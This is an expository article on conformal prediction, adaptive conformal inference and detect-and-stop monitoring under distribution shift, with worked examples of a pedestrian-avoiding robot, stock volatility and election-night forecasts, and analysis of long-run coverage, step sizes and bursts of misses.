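# Adaptive conformal inference and detect-and-stop monitoring under distribution shift

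## Prediction sets, changing data and two ways to respond

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting error margins around the output of a predictive model. Instead of a single best guess, it gives a prediction set, which is a set of possible outcomes chosen before the real one is seen. The set should contain the real outcome with a probability the user picks in advance, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed the method in the late 1990s. Much of its appeal in machine learning is that it treats the model as a black box. The probability holds even for a neural network that nobody understands or a model that predicts badly, though a bad model's sets will be large.

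Prediction sets rely on the assumption that new cases resemble the cases used to measure the model's errors, and often this stops being true. Statisticians call a change in the process that generates the data after that measurement a distribution shift. One of two broad responses is adaptive conformal inference, which keeps correcting the size of the sets as errors come in. The other is detect-and-stop monitoring, which tests for a change and, once the evidence is strong enough, raises an alarm and switches to a fallback, such as braking, landing or passing control to a person.

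### A robot, a pedestrian and a circle

A small robot is crossing a busy square. Ten times a second, its software predicts where a nearby pedestrian will be at the next time step. The software draws a circle around the predicted point, and the robot steers to stay outside it.

Real designs are only slightly more complicated. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built a planner of this kind and tested it in simulations with pedestrians, including one of a self-driving car at an intersection. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, put a later version on a four-legged robot. Its camera and laser scanner locate pedestrians ten times a second, and the robot slows, turns or brakes when its planned path comes too close to them.

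How large should the circle be? The usual answer is a recipe called split conformal prediction. It starts with a score, a number that measures how badly an outcome fits the model's prediction. For the robot, the natural score is the distance between where the pedestrian was predicted to be and where the pedestrian actually went. Next come calibration data, examples that played no part in training the model. Say the engineers have recorded 99 walks by 99 different people and taken one score from each. They also choose a target miss rate, written α, where a miss is an outcome that falls outside its prediction set. Take α = 0.1. With n calibration scores, the recipe sorts them and picks the one at position

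k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the 90th smallest. If the 90th smallest error is 6 centimetres, the circle gets a radius of 6 centimetres. (The robot also has to leave room for the two bodies. Guo and colleagues use radii of 35 centimetres for the robot and 25 for a person.)

The "+ 1" keeps coverage from falling slightly short of the target. With 100 calibration scores, taking the 90th smallest would give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%. The formula gives the 91st, which raises coverage to 90.1%. With fewer than nine scores, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and only an infinite circle can guarantee the target coverage.

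The guarantee holds for any score. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that the choice still matters a great deal, because sets built from random scores cover at the right rate but are useless. With plain distance as the score, a strolling adult and a running child get the same circle. Dividing the distance by an estimate of each prediction's uncertainty would give the child a larger circle.

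### Why the next score's rank is uniform

The guarantee relies on the data being exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though the cards are not independent.

Suppose the 99 calibration scores and the next pedestrian's score, which nobody has seen yet, are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the new score's rank among all 100 is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The new score exceeds the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 91 or higher, which has probability 10 in 100. This proof doesn't assume that the scores are normally distributed, or anything about the model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the general version: without ties, coverage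 lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), and ties can only increase it.

This is also why the example takes one score per walk. Errors from the same person a tenth of a second apart tend to be similar. If someone has just swerved, the predictor will probably be wrong several times in a row, and shuffling the errors would break up that run. So consecutive errors are not exchangeable, even when nothing about the square has changed.

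Lindemann and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a whole recorded trajectory as one data point. If the chance of a miss at each of T steps is at most δ/T, the chance of any miss in the whole mission is at most δ. One simulation used δ = 0.05, T = 20 and 2,000 calibration trajectories, which meant taking the 1,996th smallest score at each step. Every position fell inside its predicted region in 498 of 500 new trajectories.

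That statement covers an entire mission, which is what a safety engineer would want, but it requires a lot of data. A one-minute crossing at ten predictions a second has 600 steps, so the same δ allows a miss rate of 1 in 12,000 at each step. The recipe then needs at least 11,999 recorded walks to give a finite circle. The new walk must also still be exchangeable with the recorded ones.

### When prediction errors double

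That can fail in many ways, such as when the light fades or a football crowd arrives. The robot can also cause the shift. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, point out that people move differently when a robot changes its plan, so the guarantee for circles fixed in advance no longer holds. Lindemann and colleagues explicitly assume that this problem doesn't arise, and they say the assumption could fail when a robot gets too close to a pedestrian, which is also when the circle matters most.

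Suppose every prediction error doubles in size while the circle stays at 6 centimetres. An error then falls outside the circle whenever it would previously have exceeded 3 centimetres. If the errors follow independent bell curves of equal width σ in the two directions, the chance that an error exceeds a radius r is exp(−r²/2σ²). Halving r takes the fourth root of that chance, so the miss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.1^(1/4), or about 0.56. For the robot, that is an increase from about one miss a second to between five and six.

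More calibration data of the old kind would not help. A million walks recorded before the change would only pin down the wrong radius more precisely. Refreshing the data helps, but it can be too slow, as an example from finance shows. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, predicted the daily volatility of stocks, using a method that held its miss level fixed but recomputed its threshold from the last 1,250 trading days. During the 2008 financial crisis it failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company. (This was not a typical stock. The four in their main comparison came from a pool of twelve, and they picked those four because the failure was clear.)

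Some methods can correct for a distribution shift, but they require some knowledge of the shift in advance. One reweights the calibration data, which requires a good estimate of how the mix of inputs has changed and assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same. Another enlarges the prediction sets enough to maintain coverage under every distribution within a chosen distance of the old one.

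### Three meanings of "90% coverage"

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction sets. Coverage guarantees differ in what they average over, and these differences matter a lot once the data distribution changes.

The split conformal guarantee is for marginal coverage, which averages over the random draw of the data, including the calibration set. If a thousand firms each recorded their own 99 walks, set their own radius and then met one new pedestrian, about 900 of them would have that pedestrian inside the circle. The guarantee does not give the miss rate of any particular firm's robot. It also averages over kinds of pedestrian. If one pedestrian in twenty is a child, the circle could miss half of the children and still reach 90% overall, as long as it covered about 92% of the adults.

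Coverage given the past, also called training-conditional coverage, is the probability that the next outcome is covered, given everything seen so far. Once a firm has its 99 scores, its radius is fixed, and so is its robot's true coverage, which will be too low at some firms by chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for independent data without ties, this coverage follows a known distribution, which is Beta(90, 10) for 99 scores and α = 0.1. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about three percentage points, so roughly one robot in six would have coverage below 87%. With 999 scores, the standard deviation falls to about one point.

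For a stream of data the past keeps growing, and the requirement becomes

P(Y_t ∈ C_t | everything observed before step t) ≥ 1 − α

at every step t, where Y_t is the outcome and C_t the prediction set. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, take this as the goal for drifting data, and they grade a method by adding up its expected distance from the target over all steps. Of the three meanings, this is the one closest to what the robot's operator needs, since it concerns this robot and its next step.

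Long-run coverage is the share of outcomes covered over the whole of one realised sequence. Its great strength is that it need not involve probability, so a method can achieve it on any sequence, even one picked by an adversary. But Liang and colleagues note that a correct long-run share does not ensure reliable coverage at any individual time, and that sets can reach it while using no information about the data. For instance, the robot could draw a circle around the entire square for nine steps, draw nothing on the tenth, and repeat. Its long-run coverage would be exactly 90%, but its coverage given the past would always be either 1 or 0, and the circles would contain no information about where anybody is.

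Without a shift, these distinctions mostly don't matter. With independent data and a fixed calibration set, a robot's long-run coverage settles at its coverage given the past, so an unlucky firm stays at about 86%. If the recipe instead adds each new data point to the calibration set, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for exchangeable data without ties, long-run coverage converges to the target. After a shift, the distinctions matter because a method can bring the share of outcomes covered back to 90% while the probability of coverage at a given step is far from 90%.

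### Keep correcting, or test and stop

Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference (ACI) to keep a system running through a shift. The rule widens the next prediction set after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. When the robot's errors double, misses become more frequent and the circle grows until only about one outcome in ten falls outside it again. This works even if nobody notices that something changed. Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run share of misses approaches α whatever process generates the data. The robot of Guo and colleagues uses a rule derived from ACI, which adjusts a separate error bound for each of the twelve steps the robot predicts ahead.

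Detect-and-stop monitoring does not change the circle but checks whether exchangeability, the assumption behind it, still holds. Under exchangeability the ranks of new scores are uniform, so a long run of scores near the top of the ranking is evidence that something has changed. A test martingale accumulates this evidence. It is the wealth of a bettor who plays fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 1%, however long the monitor runs. After an alarm, the robot switches to the fallback. This approach has two weaknesses: the robot drives with a circle that is too small until the monitor detects the change, and the fallback itself may not be safe. Guo and colleagues separately count the moments when not even braking passes their robot's safety check.

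Robots work in episodes, each a bounded operation such as a drive, a flight or a single crossing of the square, and nobody approves a robot on its long-run average alone. Before the robot goes out among people, somebody will probably have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Guo and colleagues prove a bound on the long-run share of time steps at which the robot comes too close to someone, with an allowance for undetected people and for moments when no action passes the check. Their experiments measure the share of episodes with at least one collision. A low value of one does not by itself imply a low value of the other. It therefore matters which of the two responses, if either, supports a claim about the next episode.

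## How adaptive conformal inference holds its long-run error rate

ACI leaves the predictor alone and changes one number. In the split conformal recipe, it replaces the fixed target miss rate α with a working level, written α_t, which moves after every outcome. A lower working level picks a score further up the sorted list of calibration scores and so gives a larger set. Gibbs and Candès move the level by the rule

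α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the outcome at step t was a miss and 0 if it was not. The step size γ is a small positive number that sets how far the level moves.

With α = 0.1, a miss lowers the level by 0.9γ and a success raises it by 0.1γ. Nine successes therefore undo one miss, so the level holds steady only when about one outcome in ten is a miss.

### Eight steps by hand

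This example uses the robot with 99 calibration scores, just after its prediction errors have doubled. Suppose the 90th, 94th, 95th, 98th and 99th smallest calibration errors are 6.0, 6.6, 6.8, 7.8 and 8.5 centimetres. The step size is γ = 0.05, ten times what Gibbs and Candès use, so that the adjustment is visible within a few steps. The new errors are invented.

| Step | Working level | Position in list | Radius (cm) | New error (cm) | Result | Next level |
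|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th | 6.0 | 7.1 | miss | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 95th | 6.8 | 4.0 | covered | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94th | 6.6 | 9.2 | miss | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 99th | 8.5 | 7.9 | covered | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98th | 7.8 | 10.4 | miss | −0.025 |
| 6 | −0.025 | beyond the end | infinite | 5.2 | covered | −0.020 |
| 7 | −0.020 | beyond the end | infinite | 12.3 | covered | −0.015 |
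| 8 | −0.015 | beyond the end | infinite | 6.0 | covered | −0.010 |

Three misses in five steps push the level below zero, which makes the circle infinite. The level then rises by 0.005 per step, and the circle becomes finite again at step 13.

In this example, covering nine in ten of the doubled errors takes a radius of 12 centimetres, but the largest error on the old list is 8.5, so no finite circle can be larger than that. If the errors follow the bell curves of the previous section, even an 8.5-centimetre circle misses about 32% of the time. The share of misses can then settle at 10% only if the circle is infinite on roughly seven steps in ten. The average would be right, but on those steps a robot that must stay outside the circle would have no permitted position.

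One remedy is to keep refreshing the list, as Gibbs and Candès do in both their experiments. Another is to drop the list and adjust the radius directly.

### Adjusting the radius directly

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, study the rule

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α),

where q_t is the threshold that a score must exceed to count as a miss (for the robot, the radius) and η is a step size in the same units as the score. The signs are reversed because a larger threshold gives a larger set. With η = 0.5 centimetres, each miss adds 4.5 millimetres to the radius and each success takes off half a millimetre. After the errors double, the average drift carries the radius from 6 to 10 centimetres in about 37 steps, or just under four seconds. At that point one outcome in five is still a miss, and the last two centimetres take longer because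 the drift weakens as the miss rate nears its target.

This rule is online gradient descent on the quantile loss. After each observation, it moves the threshold q a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The loss is (1 − α)(s − q) if the score s is above q, and α(q − s) otherwise. With α = 0.1 and a radius of 6 centimetres, an error of 8 centimetres gives a loss of 1.8 and an error of 4 centimetres gives a loss of 0.2. Widening the circle slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per centimetre when the outcome is a miss and increases it by 0.1 per centimetre otherwise. These changes cancel on average when one outcome in ten is a miss, so the radius with the lowest expected loss is the 90th percentile of the errors. The slope of the loss in q is −(1 − α) after a miss and α after a success, so gradient descent with step size η gives exactly the rule above.

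Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani show that ACI is a special case of the direct rule, in which each score is replaced by its rank among past scores. Ranks always lie between 0 and 1, so ACI's guarantee holds for scores of any size, but its sets are occasionally infinite or empty. The direct rule avoids infinite sets, but its guarantee requires bounded scores, though the bound need not be known. If all scores lie between −b and b and the threshold starts at zero, the share of misses after T steps is within (b + η)/(ηT) of α.

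### Why the long-run average comes right

The proof for ACI assumes that the level starts between 0 and 1, that a negative level gives an infinite set, and that a level above 1 gives an empty set.

First, the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update moves it by less than γ, because α − err_t lies strictly between −1 and 1. To get below −γ, the level would already have to be negative and then fall again. But a negative level gives an infinite set, which cannot miss, so the next update raises the level. Similarly, a level above 1 gives an empty set, which always misses, so the next update lowers it.

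Next, add up the first T updates. The level after them is

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses),

and rearranging gives

(number of misses)/T − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT).

The right-hand side contains only two levels, and both lie in a known range. They differ by at most max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ, so

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(γT).

As T grows, the right-hand side shrinks to zero.

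This argument uses no probability, so it holds for every individual sequence of outcomes. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) restates the proof and lists the assumptions it does not need, including exogeneity (that the outcomes do not depend on what the system does). So the bound still holds when pedestrians react to the robot.

The argument also requires no assumptions about the predictor. A predictor that always places the pedestrian far from their true position would get the same bound, but most of its circles would be infinite.

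For α = α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. It guarantees an error rate within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 steps, which is half an hour for a robot making ten predictions a second and about 72 years for a forecaster making one prediction per trading day. If the robot makes a one-minute crossing, which is 600 steps, the bound is 30 percentage points.

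Most of that allowance is for too few misses, which is the safer kind of error. Misses exceed the target only if the level ends lower than it began. The level begins at 0.1 and cannot fall below −0.0045, so the number of misses in the first T steps can exceed αT by at most 0.1045/0.005, or 20.9. A 600-step crossing that starts at this level has at most 80 misses, against a target of 60. A later stretch of the same length can have more, because the level may be much higher when it begins. The long-run average can therefore be correct even if the run contains a burst, a stretch in which misses are much more frequent than the target.

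The proof needs the infinite set to stop the level from falling, so it no longer holds if an engineer caps the robot's circle at half a metre to let the robot move. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) has the same problem because it replaces the infinite set with a finite one based on the largest score in the calibration data. That set can miss, so the level has no automatic floor. To recover a guarantee, the paper assumes that the chance of a miss with this largest set is always below α by some fixed margin, which could fail to hold in a severe enough shift.

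### Choosing the step size

The bound shrinks as γ grows, and with γ = 1 it is only 1.9/T. But at that step size, a single miss takes the level from 0.1 to −0.8, and the next nine circles are infinite. The average error rate approaches its target quickly because most of the circles are infinite and so contain no information.

A very small step, by contrast, makes the level adapt slowly. Gibbs and Candès work through an idealised case in which the right level is a constant α* and the random variation averages out. Suppose the level starts at 0.1 and α* is 0.02. With γ = 0.005, the gap between them halves about every 150 steps, and by the time it has closed, the method has made (0.1 − 0.02)/0.005 = 16 more misses than the target allows. Making γ ten times larger cuts both numbers about tenfold. The same case shows that the general bound is close to the best possible without knowledge of the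 starting point, since the only real change is that |α_1 − α*| replaces max{α_1, 1 − α_1}.

Gibbs and Candès chose a step size of γ = 0.005 because it kept the levels fairly stable while still letting them change fast enough. They found that larger values also protected against shifts, and that very small ones behaved like a method that does not adapt. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, describe ACI's performance as highly sensitive to γ, since small values adapt slowly and large ones make coverage unstable. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) describes the same trade-off for rules that adjust the threshold directly. Aggressive settings can restore coverage quickly but make both coverage and interval width oscillate, while cautious ones can leave coverage too low for a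 long time. Several later methods tune the step size as they run.

Gibbs and Candès also prove a theorem about the trade-off, which concerns the probability of a miss at a single step. They model the environment as a hidden Markov chain. At each step it is in some unseen state A_t, such as daylight, dusk or a football crowd, and the next state depends only on the current one. Given the states, the data points are independent, and each one's distribution depends only on its state. They assume that the score and the calibration list stay fixed, and that the working level and the state together have a unique long-run distribution. They also assume that the process starts in that distribution, as if the system had already been running for a long time.

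Let M(p | a) be the probability of a miss at working level p in state a. The theorem makes two assumptions about it. Changing p by some amount changes M by at most L times as much, and every state has a right level α*_a at which M is exactly α. Let D be the average size of the change in the right level from one step to the next. Then

E[(M(α_t | A_t) − α)²] ≤ L(1 + γ)D/γ + Lγ/2.

The first term comes from lagging behind the environment and falls as γ grows, while the second comes from jitter and rises with γ. The best balance is γ = √(2D), so a faster-changing environment needs a larger step.

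This theorem gives discouraging numerical bounds. Suppose the right level switches between 0.1 and 0.02 once every thousand steps on average. Then D is 0.00008 and the best γ is about 0.013. L must be at least 5, because in the harder state the miss probability rises from 0 to 0.1 as the level goes from 0 to 0.02. The bound on the mean squared gap is then at least 0.064, which allows a typical gap of 25 percentage points between the miss probability and its 10% target. Reducing that gap to five points would require switches about 640,000 steps apart, or 18 hours for the robot. Actual behaviour is probably much better, since the inequality is loose. Gibbs and Candès do not expect the assumptions to hold exactly in practice, though they consider the results representative of how ACI behaves. The theorem is more useful as a guide to how γ should scale than as a source of numbers for a safety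 case.

In the same model, the share of misses also settles at least as fast as it would for independent coin flips, because several misses lower the level and make another miss less likely. An environment that stays in a difficult state for a long time can work against this by producing many misses together.

### Stock volatility and election night

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on two real datasets, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. On the first, the stock data from the previous section, they compared ACI with the fixed-level method that failed in the 2008 crisis. They measured a day's volatility V as the square of that day's return and used a standard volatility model to compute the prediction σ². The score was the prediction error divided by the prediction, |V − σ²|/σ². They tracked the share of days covered in a moving window of 500 trading days.

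This local coverage strayed far from 90% with the fixed level, but with ACI it stayed within the range expected if each day independently had a 10% chance of a miss, even for Fannie Mae in 2008. ACI did well on all twelve stocks and indices tested. This is good evidence that the rule works over two years, but much weaker evidence that it works over two weeks, because ten misses in a row would lower coverage in a 500-day window by only 1.8 percentage points, not far above the standard deviation of 1.3 points expected by chance.

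They then repeated the experiment, changing only the score, to the plain error |V − σ²|. ACI's local coverage swung widely around 90%, though a larger γ helped somewhat. Volatility can be many times higher in a crisis than in a calm year, and so can the plain error, so the right threshold keeps moving. Dividing the error by σ² removes most of that movement, which leaves less for ACI to correct. The long-run bound is the same for both scores, so an engineer can't use it to choose which of the two systems to deploy.

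The election experiment was modelled on a forecast that *The Washington Post* ran on the night of the 2020 US presidential election. Gibbs and Candès used the results already in to predict Joe Biden's vote total in each of about 3,000 counties from its age, sex and ethnic make-up, income and education. Eastern counties tend to report before western ones, so the data drift through the night. To reproduce this, they ordered the counties by time zone, from the east coast to Hawaii, and shuffled them within each zone. They started predicting after 500 counties and refitted the model for each prediction.

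The fixed-level method had large drops in coverage when the time zone changed. ACI's coverage stayed near 90% throughout, measured over windows of 300 counties. This is better than the theory guarantees, which is only that average coverage over about 2,600 predictions will be within seven percentage points of the target. But the test was easier than a real election night because each county's result arrived before the next prediction. Real results can come in batches, a case Gibbs and Candès leave as an open problem.

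Later tests have been less favorable. Jun and Ohn predicted the share price of the insurer AIG over 3,000 observations on either side of 15 September 2008, when the price collapsed. They used three existing prediction models, each with a self-tuning version of ACI, and coverage dropped sharply before gradually recovering. Their score was in the units of the share price, whose scale changed drastically, so the choice of score may explain the contrast with Fannie Mae as much as the choice of method does.

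### When outcomes arrive late or never

Every update needs err_t, which requires knowing whether the set contained the outcome. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) points out that most online conformal methods assume the true outcome is revealed at every step. This is nearly true for the robot's next-step predictions, since a tenth of a second later the camera usually shows where the pedestrian went. It is less true for predictions further ahead, or when a pedestrian walks behind a van.

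Delay is the easier problem. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) analyse outcomes that arrive τ steps after the prediction. Their rule computes the level for step t + τ from the level and the result at step t. With τ = 5, step 6 depends on step 1 and step 7 on step 2, so the process splits into five separate copies of ACI, each updating every fifth step. The original bound holds for each copy, and combining the copies multiplies it by τ. For a robot predicting twelve steps ahead, the bound rises from 181/T to 2,172/T and takes six hours instead of half an hour to fall to one percentage point. The hidden-Markov theorem also carries over, except that D now measures how far the right level moves in τ steps. In their simulations, a delay's effect often depended on its length relative to the time over which past errors remain informative, though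 the strength of this relationship varied with the kind of data.

Controlling the long-run error rate is harder when some outcomes are never observed. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) study a robot arm that learns from a person who only occasionally corrects it. If they see the outcome at step t with a known probability p_t, they divide the step size by p_t and update only when they see it. At p_t = 0.1, each observed miss counts ten times, to account for the nine others expected to go unobserved. They state a bound on the actual share of misses, but this is too strong because an unlucky run of unobserved misses would not affect the updates. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) gives the more careful guarantee that long-run coverage holds in expectation. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge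 that their guarantee is about the long run, while real robots run for a limited time.

But what if nobody knows why some outcomes are missing? Tu and Giesecke make the limits precise. Their method predicts outcomes for one unit, such as a Tokyo stock, using fresh outcomes from similar units, such as American stocks that have already finished trading. It updates the working level only when the target's own outcome comes to light. On those revealed rounds, the identity from the ACI proof still holds exactly:

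share of misses on revealed rounds − α = (α − final level)/(γ × number of revealed rounds).

For example, if the level ends at 0.04 after 120 revealed rounds with γ = 0.01, the sets missed on exactly 15% of those rounds.

No such identity holds for the hidden rounds. Let π be the probability that an outcome is revealed, and m the miss rate among revealed outcomes. The overall miss probability can be anything from πm, if no hidden outcome is a miss, to πm + (1 − π), if they all are. If one outcome in five is revealed and 10% of those are misses, the range is 2% to 82%. Tu and Giesecke prove that every value in the range is consistent with the same observed data, so collecting more data of the same kind cannot narrow it.

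If every outcome has the same chance of being revealed, regardless of its value and of what came before, then the revealed rounds are a fair sample of all rounds. Together with the assumption about the largest set, this bounds the average miss probability over all rounds. With 600 rounds, π = 0.2 and γ = 0.01, the average is at most about 20%. If revelation does depend on the outcome, the overall miss rate can exceed the target by as much as (1 − π)(1 − α), or 72 percentage points here, even when the miss rate on revealed rounds is exactly on target.

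The robot's recorded errors could easily understate its true error rate. People who suddenly change direction are harder to track, so the camera may miss the largest errors. Tu and Giesecke tested their method in cases where the chance of seeing an outcome depended on the outcome itself, and found it robust. They could check this because they had hidden the outcomes themselves, but an operator in the field cannot, because the missing outcomes are unknown.

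Their main experiments hid outcomes at random, and partial feedback still improved coverage. On hourly stock returns with one outcome in five revealed, ordinary split conformal prediction covered only 64% of outcomes for the worst-covered tenth of stocks. Adapting the level raised this to 81%, and also giving more weight to similar stocks raised it to 85%.

A system can also make the fair-sample assumption true by choosing at random when to check. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers a setting in which, on each round, the system either issues a prediction set and gets no feedback or requests the true answer. One example is a lightweight safety monitor for a language model, which can decide a case itself or pass it to a human. Over T rounds, the algorithm requests the answer on a random fraction T^(−1/3) of them, which is 10% of a thousand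 rounds or 1% of a million. Its expected coverage falls short of the chosen level by at most a constant times T^(−1/3), a bound that shrinks far more slowly than ACI's 1/T. The proof also requires the whole sequence of outcomes to be fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover pedestrians who react to the robot.

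## How a correct average can contain a run of failures

A long-run guarantee limits how many misses occur, but not when. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, illustrate this with a rule that doesn't use the data. It issues the largest possible set for the first 90% of the run and the smallest for the last 10%. On a 600-step crossing, the robot would draw a circle around the whole square 540 times and then a circle of radius zero 60 times. All the misses would fall in the last six seconds, and coverage would still be exactly 90%.

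Unlike that rule, the cycle described earlier, with nine all-covering sets followed by an empty one, can be used without knowing the length of the run in advance. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) call such a rule the trivial predictor in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*. They consider coverage alone a meaningless metric and judge methods on coverage and set size together.

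Liang and colleagues measure how far coverage given the past is from the target at each step. They prove that, for such rules, long-run coverage misses its target by no more than the average of these distances. But correct long-run coverage does not guarantee a small average distance. For any α up to one half, they show that some method issues only empty and infinite sets and has average coverage of exactly 1 − α, yet has an average distance of at least α.

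In the nine-and-one cycle, coverage given the past is ten points too high on nine steps and ninety points too low on the tenth. These errors cancel, so the average coverage has no gap. But the average size of the gaps is (9 × 10 + 90)/10, or 18 percentage points. Liang and colleagues describe this difference as "gap of average versus average of gaps".

These rules also do badly on the quantile loss, which penalises sets for being too large as well as too small. Suppose the largest possible error is D and every actual error is D/2. A constant radius of D/2 has zero loss, while Bhatnagar's rule loses 0.09D per step on average, however long it runs. ACI does much better because it responds to the data. With a well-chosen step size, its total loss exceeds that of the best constant radius by an amount that grows only like the square root of the run length. But Bhatnagar and colleagues point out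 that this bound also applies to the whole run, and that it allows serious undercoverage within a particular interval.

### How many misses ACI allows in a row

The proof of ACI's guarantee adds up its updates, and the sum doesn't have to begin at step 1. Over any window of n steps,

number of misses − αn = (level at the start − level at the end)/γ.

The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, so the right-hand side of this window identity is at most (1 + 2γ)/γ. With γ = 0.005, the number of misses in a window can exceed its target by at most 202, regardless of the window's length or the data.

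The bound of 202 excess misses is looser for shorter windows. Over 100,000 steps, it allows the miss rate to exceed the target by only 0.2 percentage points. Over a 600-step crossing, it allows 60 + 202 = 262 misses, or 44% of steps. Over 200 steps, it doesn't exclude anything, because missing every step would exceed the target of 20 misses by only 180.

If the level starts at 0.1, an unbroken run can last up to 23 misses, or 2.3 seconds for the robot. With α = 0.1, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, so the level is still slightly positive after 22 misses and a 23rd is possible. The 23rd miss makes the level negative, which makes the next set infinite and ends the run.

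If the level starts at 1, the same count gives 223 misses, or 22 seconds. A forecaster who makes one prediction per trading day could be wrong every day for more than ten months. (With only 99 calibration scores, the split conformal recipe gives an infinite circle as soon as the level is below 0.01, which shortens the two runs to 21 and 221.)

### Why quiet periods make bursts longer

Each covered outcome raises ACI's level by 0.0005, so 1,800 in a row raise it from 0.1 to 1, which takes three minutes for the robot. By then, the circle has shrunk to the size of the smallest error on the calibration list.

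In the worst case, ACI covers 2,007 outcomes in a row, misses the next 223, and repeats this forever. Its miss rate is exactly 10%, and the failures follow the successes in the same pattern as in Bhatnagar's rule. This would require errors that stay below nearly every entry on the list for more than three minutes and then exceed nearly every entry for 22 seconds, which seems unlikely with a real pedestrian.

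For a milder and more plausible case, suppose the square is quiet and prediction errors are half their usual size. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, the right circle is 3 centimetres instead of 6, and the right level is 0.1^(1/4), or about 0.56. ACI gets close to that level within two or three minutes. Then the usual crowd comes back and the errors return to their normal size.

With a long calibration list, the miss probability now equals the working level, so it jumps to 56%. On average, ACI misses about 46 of the next 100 outcomes and 148 of the next 600. A circle kept at 6 centimetres would have missed about 10 and 60 of those outcomes, respectively. So ACI can cause a burst of misses when conditions merely return to those the engineers calibrated the robot for.

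Refreshing the calibration list does not remove the problem, because the list fills up with small errors and the circle still shrinks to 3 centimetres. However, the level stays near 0.1, so only about 21 excess misses can occur before ACI has to issue infinite sets.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that these rules work by integrating past errors. If the direct rule starts from a threshold of zero, its threshold at any later time is η times the number of excess misses so far. Excess misses raise the threshold until a success is forced, and excess successes lower it until a miss is forced. Successes that build up while predictions are good therefore allow the method to miss more often later and still have the correct average. But the circle that a pedestrian needs at the next step doesn't depend on how well the robot's circles performed over the last three minutes.

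Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, describe a rule that makes this credit explicit. It uses ordinary split conformal sets unless the running total of excess misses is about to leave a permitted range. If another miss would take the total too high, the rule outputs the full set. If another success would take it too low, the rule outputs the empty set, deliberately missing because earlier sets covered the outcome too often.

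They also show that tightly limiting the total number of misses makes the prediction sets worse even when the data never change. An ideal method that misses with probability exactly 10% at every step still has a total that varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3√T after T steps, or 30 misses after 10,000 steps. A method that must keep the total within narrower limits has to keep departing from the ideal sets to correct this variation.

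If the permitted excess grows like T^(1−β), the smallest achievable number of disagreements with an ideal method grows like √T for β up to one half and like T^β for larger β. The √T rate is no faster than that of the disagreement that comes from having to learn the distribution. ACI with a fixed step size has β = 1 because its permitted excess does not grow, so some fixed fraction of its steps will always disagree with the ideal method.

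A one-sided limit on misses doesn't prevent bursts either. Mingrui Liu's *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies a strict version, where the number of misses after t steps may never exceed αt. For α = 0.1, the first nine sets must therefore be full. But unused allowance carries over, so 540 successes make room for 60 misses in a row, and Bhatnagar's rule on the 600-step crossing satisfies the constraint at every step. Liu notes that the constraint does not imply coverage over a rolling window. It also requires larger sets, even for a method that knows the distribution perfectly. Under some regularity conditions, the smallest possible total of extra set size grows like log T when measured at a time fixed in advance, and like √T when measured at the worst time, chosen in hindsight.

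### Infinite sets as the price of coverage

Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that, without assumptions about the data, only an infinite set can guarantee coverage at a given time. ACI has a weaker guarantee, so it can use infinite sets less often, but the guarantee still depends on them.

Suppose the robot's errors now all exceed the largest on its calibration list, and nobody refreshes the list. Only an infinite circle can cover the outcome. When the level is just above zero, the circle is finite, so it misses and the level falls by 0.0045. Each infinite circle then raises the level by 0.0005, so after nine of them the level is back where it was. ACI therefore settles into a cycle of one miss and nine infinite circles, with a miss rate of exactly 10%.

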